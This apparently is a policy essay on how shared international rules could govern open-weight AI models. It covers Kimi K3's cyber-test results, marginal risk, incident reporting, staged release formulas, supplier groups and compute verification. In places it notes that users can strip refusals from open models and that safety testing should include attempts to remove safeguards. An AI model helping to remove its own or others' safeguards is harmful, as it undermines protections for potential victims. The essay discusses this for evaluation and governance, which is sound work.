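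The NCSC's annual review covered 337 incidents, and techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* notes that none of the AI use the agency observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. The NCSC says AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers still exploit familiar weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The test results for K3 are consistent with these findings, since it could work its way through a poorly defended network but never built a complete browser exploit.

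The NCSC believes ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. This includes knowing which systems face the internet, fixing known security holes, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting decoys that reveal an intruder. But many organisations haven't taken these precautions, and a small hospital may not have anyone to take them. Cheap automated attacks make it worthwhile to target victims that used to be too small to bother with.

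### Which risks might move Beijing

Cheung and Wang report that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing let Moonshot publish a model as capable as K3. Webster has tried to work out which dangers would change Beijing's mind.

He thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to do it. If discontent became too widespread for the state to suppress, it would threaten the party with or without AI.

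Cyberattacks are a more likely trigger, but Webster expects the threshold to be high. China already considers itself very vulnerable to American hackers, who have better models than the open ones. A Chinese release would add to the danger only if someone else had the skill, computing power and desire to attack China and lacked only a better model. Beijing might also worry about its reputation if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad, and Webster compares this to the recriminations over Covid.

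Webster notes that even if someone showed that AI can help design a pathogen, China's leaders could respond without banning open releases. For example, they could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Only removing the material would do much for an open model, because users can strip out refusals.

Officials may also expect the Americans to meet new dangers first, as Webster suggests, and plan to block the next Chinese release if necessary. This would work if the danger appeared suddenly in a new American model and Beijing recognised it quickly. It would not help if the danger came from better ways of using models that were already public, because nobody could recall those models. A shorter lag between American and Chinese models would also give Beijing less time to decide.

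### What "marginal risk" can and cannot show

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could do anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Blaming an open model for every attack that used it would exaggerate the danger, because some attackers would otherwise have bought resold access to a closed model or used older tools. On the evidence so far, Chinese open models have probably made ordinary cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent, but there is no good public evidence that they have enabled kinds of attack that were impossible before.

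How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on what it is compared with. K3 scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which was already public, and got six steps further in the network attack. The increase is much larger when the comparison is a world without open models. If each developer compares its new model only with the last one, every release can look harmless while the total danger keeps growing. The same reasoning applies to closed models, because restricting them looks less worthwhile if open models are already extremely useful for organising cyberattacks, as a 2026 Lawfare analysis found. Developers of open and closed models can therefore each cite the other's models as a reason not to hold back their own.

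Tests like ExploitBench measure the model's skill, which is only one part of the risk. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what other resources they have, and how well the victims defend themselves. Experiments that gave similar people the same task with and without the model would come closer to measuring the added harm, as would incident reports that recorded which model the attacker used and whether another would have sufficed. Such experiments matter even more for biology, because the absence of attacks so far is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

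A measurement of marginal risk also goes out of date, but the release is permanent. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes asking whether a model with given capabilities can be released safely under current conditions. Those conditions can improve as people patch their systems or worsen as attackers learn to get more out of the same weights. The reassuring evidence from 2026 comes mostly from models that couldn't build a complete browser exploit. The leading closed models did so in about half of the ExploitBench tasks, so an open model that matched them would need a new assessment before its weights went online.

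## What shared rules could cover when weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can watch how people use the model or take it back. An official at China's industry ministry said in July 2026 that people had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The figure presumably includes small models and repeated downloads, but no government could trace the copies of even one popular model. Licence terms don't help much. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

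Some of an international safety body's jobs don't depend on either kind of control. The others have to take effect before release or through the computing power that developers need for the next model.

| Job | Would China join? | What public weights change | Whose membership it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint science | Yes, it already takes part | Researchers everywhere can study the same model | As many countries as possible, but no single one is essential |
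| Incident notices | Probably | Developers can't see misuse, and nobody can recall the model | Countries with victims and hosting companies, as well as developers |
| Common test methods | Probably, if it helps write them | Outsiders can test a model without permission | Countries with good testing laboratories |
| Limits on release | Possibly, for a short list of dangers | The rule works only before publication | Every country with a developer near the limit |
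| Verified limits on training | Unlikely for now | The limit can't affect models already published | The United States, China and the chip-making countries first |

### Science, incident notices and tests

According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017. Open weights make joint research easier, because laboratories in Beijing and London can run the same experiment on identical copies of a model. This research could also continue without the US government, as long as American scientists contributed.

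Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of working with a rival on AI safety: it could make AI in general more dangerous, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let someone plant a hidden flaw. They judged that writing shared protocols is less risky than building shared infrastructure or testing models together, because a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Their examples include standards for AI incidents, which would define an incident, set how serious it must be before anyone has to report it, and specify who receives which information. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September still has none of these provisions.

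The developer of an open model may never hear of its misuse, so most reports would have to come from victims, hosting companies and security firms. A useful notice would include the model and version, whether somebody had modified it, and the weakness the attacker exploited, so that other countries could fix the same weakness. Because victims could be anywhere, the reporting system needs a wide membership, and WAICO could help by passing notices to members that have no testing institute.

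Open weights help most with testing. A Chinese institute could examine an American open model without permission, as CAISI did with Chinese models. Bucknall and colleagues still put joint evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation, because testing whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons involves information that governments don't want rivals to see.

An open model avoids part of that problem. American and Chinese testers could each download it, run an agreed set of public tests and compare their scores, without either side having to show the other a private model or a secret test. If the scores differed, the cause would have to be in the methods, because the model would be identical.

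They would still have to agree on what to test, since China's official tests are mostly about content. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) suggests limiting some talks to the safety of commercial products. That would be an easy place to start, but it would leave out the cyber and biological capabilities that make open weights worrying.

Any shared method for testing open models should also include an attempt to remove their safeguards, since users will try to do so. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before releasing them in 2025.

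### What happens when one producer stays out

Suppose every country with a leading AI developer except one agrees to hold back the weights of any model that can build a complete browser exploit. In January, developers in the member countries build such models and keep the weights private, but the developer in the remaining country also builds one that month and publishes its weights.

Attackers anywhere, including in the member countries, can now download the capability. The members have lost customers to the holdout without becoming safer. Their developers can also correctly say that publishing a similar model would now add little danger, so the agreement will probably start to break down. The members' restraint still matters only for models more dangerous than the holdout's.

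If the holdout is a year behind the members, their restraint delays the public release of such weights by a year instead of preventing it. The agreement's value then depends on what defenders do with that year.

Commey has a formula for a similar case, in which a developer gives selected defenders a model before everyone else gets it. The chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model is:

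P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the head start in years. The rate at which defenders put protection in place is μ, so they take 1/μ years on average. The rate at which attackers get an equivalent model by some other route, such as theft, is λ. Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, which means about five months for the defender and just over a year for the attacker. With a one-year head start:

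P = 2.5 / 3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)) ≈ 0.70

The table adds a slow defender, such as a small hospital, that takes two years on average (μ = 0.5).

| How far behind the holdout is | Quick defender protected in time | Slow defender protected in time |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the members | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |
| 2 years | 72% | 33% |
| Never catches up | 72% | 34% |

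Nobody has measured these rates, so the pattern matters more than the percentages. A one-year delay protects quick defenders almost as well as a permanent ban, because some attackers would have found another route anyway. Slow defenders gain much less. If the slow defender could cut its average time from two years to one, its chance with a one-year head start would rise from 26 to 44 per cent. That is better than its chance at the two-year average if the holdout never published. Members might therefore get more from helping hospitals install patches than from lengthening the delay. None of this applies to biological weapons if a defence would take years to develop.

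The delay from an agreement on release lasts only until the fastest holdout passes the limit. The agreement therefore has to include the producers closest to the limit, but it could start without most of the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Those estimates are about developing models, but a limit on publishing them would work in much the same way. On these figures, China's participation would add roughly a year and a half of delay.

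Members would have few ways to stop a determined holdout. They could forbid their own cloud companies to host its model, but this would inconvenience honest customers more than criminals. American chip controls may slow the training of the next model, but Commey points out that they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Offering the holdout something during the year, such as chips or access to the members' models, would probably work better.

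### Releasing a model in stages

Developers have delayed releasing weights before. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after people could start using the model online. A shared rule could require developers to delay release in a similar way for any model above an agreed capability limit, and to give defenders access first.

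By the same formula, 11 days would give the quick defender only about a 7 per cent chance of being ready. A fixed waiting period could easily be too short to protect anyone, so Commey would tie release to results, such as tested patches, protected systems and fixes to widely used open-source software. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which reports security holes found with AI to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. It could in principle track this kind of progress, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly the holes get fixed.

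Delay can also hurt defenders more than attackers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Commey gives the example of Hugging Face, which used an open model to analyse July's attack after commercial closed models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. A foreign intelligence service can often steal a withheld model or buy access through a middleman, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't.

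Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, counting both the benefits of access and the harm from misuse. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, keeping the model closed in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for keeping the model closed rose to 32 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, but they do show that a rule to hold back every capable model could easily do more harm than good, so the limit should cover only specific dangerous skills.

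A developer could give some defenders their own copies of a model without publishing it. Commey suggests this for incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure, who would run a vetted model on their own machines. But each extra copy makes a leak more likely, so this would suit a few hundred organisations better than every software maintainer.

Developers would need a reason to accept a timetable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American companies antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan is meant to win customers back from Chinese models, so Beijing wouldn't join it as written. But a shared rule could borrow part of it by allowing developers to publish a model once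 it passes a test.

### Testing before release and accepting each other's results

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered scheme in which AI safety institutes would help define which models developers may release. Without common standards, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Under mutual recognition, Chinese and American laboratories could each test their own country's models using the same methods.

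A government might pass a model from its own national champion that should have failed. Open weights partly remedy this, because anyone can repeat the test after publication. If a Chinese laboratory passed a model that was plainly over the limit, CAISI could show this within weeks. That would be too late to stop the release, but other countries could refuse to accept the laboratory's next result.

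The same check doesn't work for closed models, which most leading American companies make. Outsiders could easily audit China's testers but hardly audit American ones, so China would have good reason to object. The United States could answer by letting a third country test its closed models under supervision. Singapore would be a plausible choice, since it belongs to the network of safety institutes and has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

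China's conduct suggests it could accept common tests more easily than it could accept foreign testers with a veto over its companies. In July 2026 it joined the United States and the 19 other APEC economies in a statement that backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). An agreed test would define what counts as strong security assurance.

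### A group of suppliers

A small group of countries that produce AI models could agree on which AI exports need a licence, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear technology. China joined that group in 2004. The arrangement suits AI in one respect, because only a few countries can produce a frontier model.

Supplier groups suit open weights less well, because they mostly control sales to particular customers and often exempt information that is already public. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers weapons and technology with military uses, has such an exemption. A supplier group for AI would have to treat the first publication of a dangerous model as the most serious export, because it reaches every possible customer at once. China's draft licensing rules already treat a first release as an export, though they would license it automatically.

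*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that export controls stop working when countries compete by loosening their own rules. A supplier group for AI would face this risk, because each member would gain users by approving a model that the others had refused. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, partly addresses this problem. Its members tell each other when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer can't just go to the next country. AI producers could likewise tell each other when they block a release.

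Countries without a frontier developer might see the group as a cartel. China has criticised exclusive technology groups for years and would find it awkward to help found one, especially in front of WAICO's members. It could defend the group more easily if the list of forbidden skills were short and members helped other countries use safer models.

### Limits on training

The draft treaty written at MIRI would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly ten times the 10²⁴ limit. Members would also have to keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

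A limit like this weakens as algorithms improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the ban in a little over four years:

10²⁶ / 3^4.2 ≈ 10²⁴

They would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable, which is much harder to justify and police. They admit they dislike this restriction, but see no way to make the agreement last without it.

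The treaty would also have to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would need to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones, and the drafters expect those controls to be more invasive. They would probably be unworkable if the model's weights were public. Published weights also let a developer build on another developer's finished model, so a limit on training should count the computing used to train the original as well as any new training.

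Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what data centres are doing and whether anyone has a hidden one:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

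The last three could start soon, but it is uncertain how well they would work, because a government might need only a few loyal people to keep a secret. The first three could give stronger evidence, but engineers still have to build or test much of the equipment.

Compute verification covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, such as training a frontier model or running one for millions of customers. It doesn't necessarily cover a criminal group that runs a downloaded model on a few servers. It can therefore help prevent the next dangerous model, but it can't do much about the ones already published.

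Inspections could also expose company secrets, and governments might try to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that countries might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Negotiators have dealt with similar fears before. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory with sensors whose resolution was agreed in advance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's underground nuclear tests to try out verification methods. American and Chinese engineers could develop and test monitoring equipment together before either government accepted a limit. Bucknall and colleagues consider this one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on, and suggest developing the equipment in the open so that outsiders can look for hidden flaws.

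An agency modelled on the IAEA could run the inspections, but it couldn't punish China or the United States, the two countries that matter most. The IAEA reports violations mainly to the UN Security Council, where both have vetoes. The MIRI draft instead gives control to an executive council that would start with only those two countries. This reflects who has the power, but it would be hard to reconcile with China's promises of an equal voice for developing countries. An agency without the power to punish would still be useful, because if it credibly reported cheating, the other members would know to stop relying on the agreement.

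Neither government is close to accepting this. The recent understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI is far less demanding, and neither side has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Some American politicians want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. China would probably still be reluctant to accept a cap while it is behind.

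### Could national controls become part of a common rule?

China's draft licensing system includes a check before a leading model is first released. The American framework tests for a dangerous skill but excludes open-weight models. A shared rule would need the Chinese check before release and a test more like the American one.

Some of China's stated reasons would fit such a rule. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to keep dangerous technology from non-state groups, keep AI under human control and advance international governance, Global Times reported. It also said it had referred to international practice in drafting the list, according to ChinaTalk. The same announcement would ban exports of some techniques for genetically modifying pathogens, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). That ban covers biology, not AI models,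 but it shows officials can write a rule around a specific danger.

Most of the surrounding policy looks like rivalry. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Beijing is signalling that it will keep advancing in industries where it has a growing advantage, even as its relations with the West become steadier. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of turning technology into a weapon after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation. Washington's reasons for removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies included supply-chain and data-security risks, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Officials who see the other country's AI mainly as a threat will be tempted to use a safety rule against that country's companies.

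For now, the two systems mainly serve national interests, but they could support a narrow common rule without large changes. Each government could promise to stop its developers from publishing any model that fails an agreed test of whether it can help with biological weapons. This would protect both countries and cost their companies little revenue, since hardly any customers need that help. The rule overlaps with separate proposals by Amodei and the Chinese scholar Huang Li.

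Once the draft takes effect, China could enforce the rule through its licences by refusing automatic approval to any model that failed the test. The US would probably need a new law, because its export controls generally don't cover published information and a ban on publishing weights could face a free-speech challenge. Each government could check that the other was keeping its promise without sending inspectors, by downloading any model the other's companies published and running the test itself.
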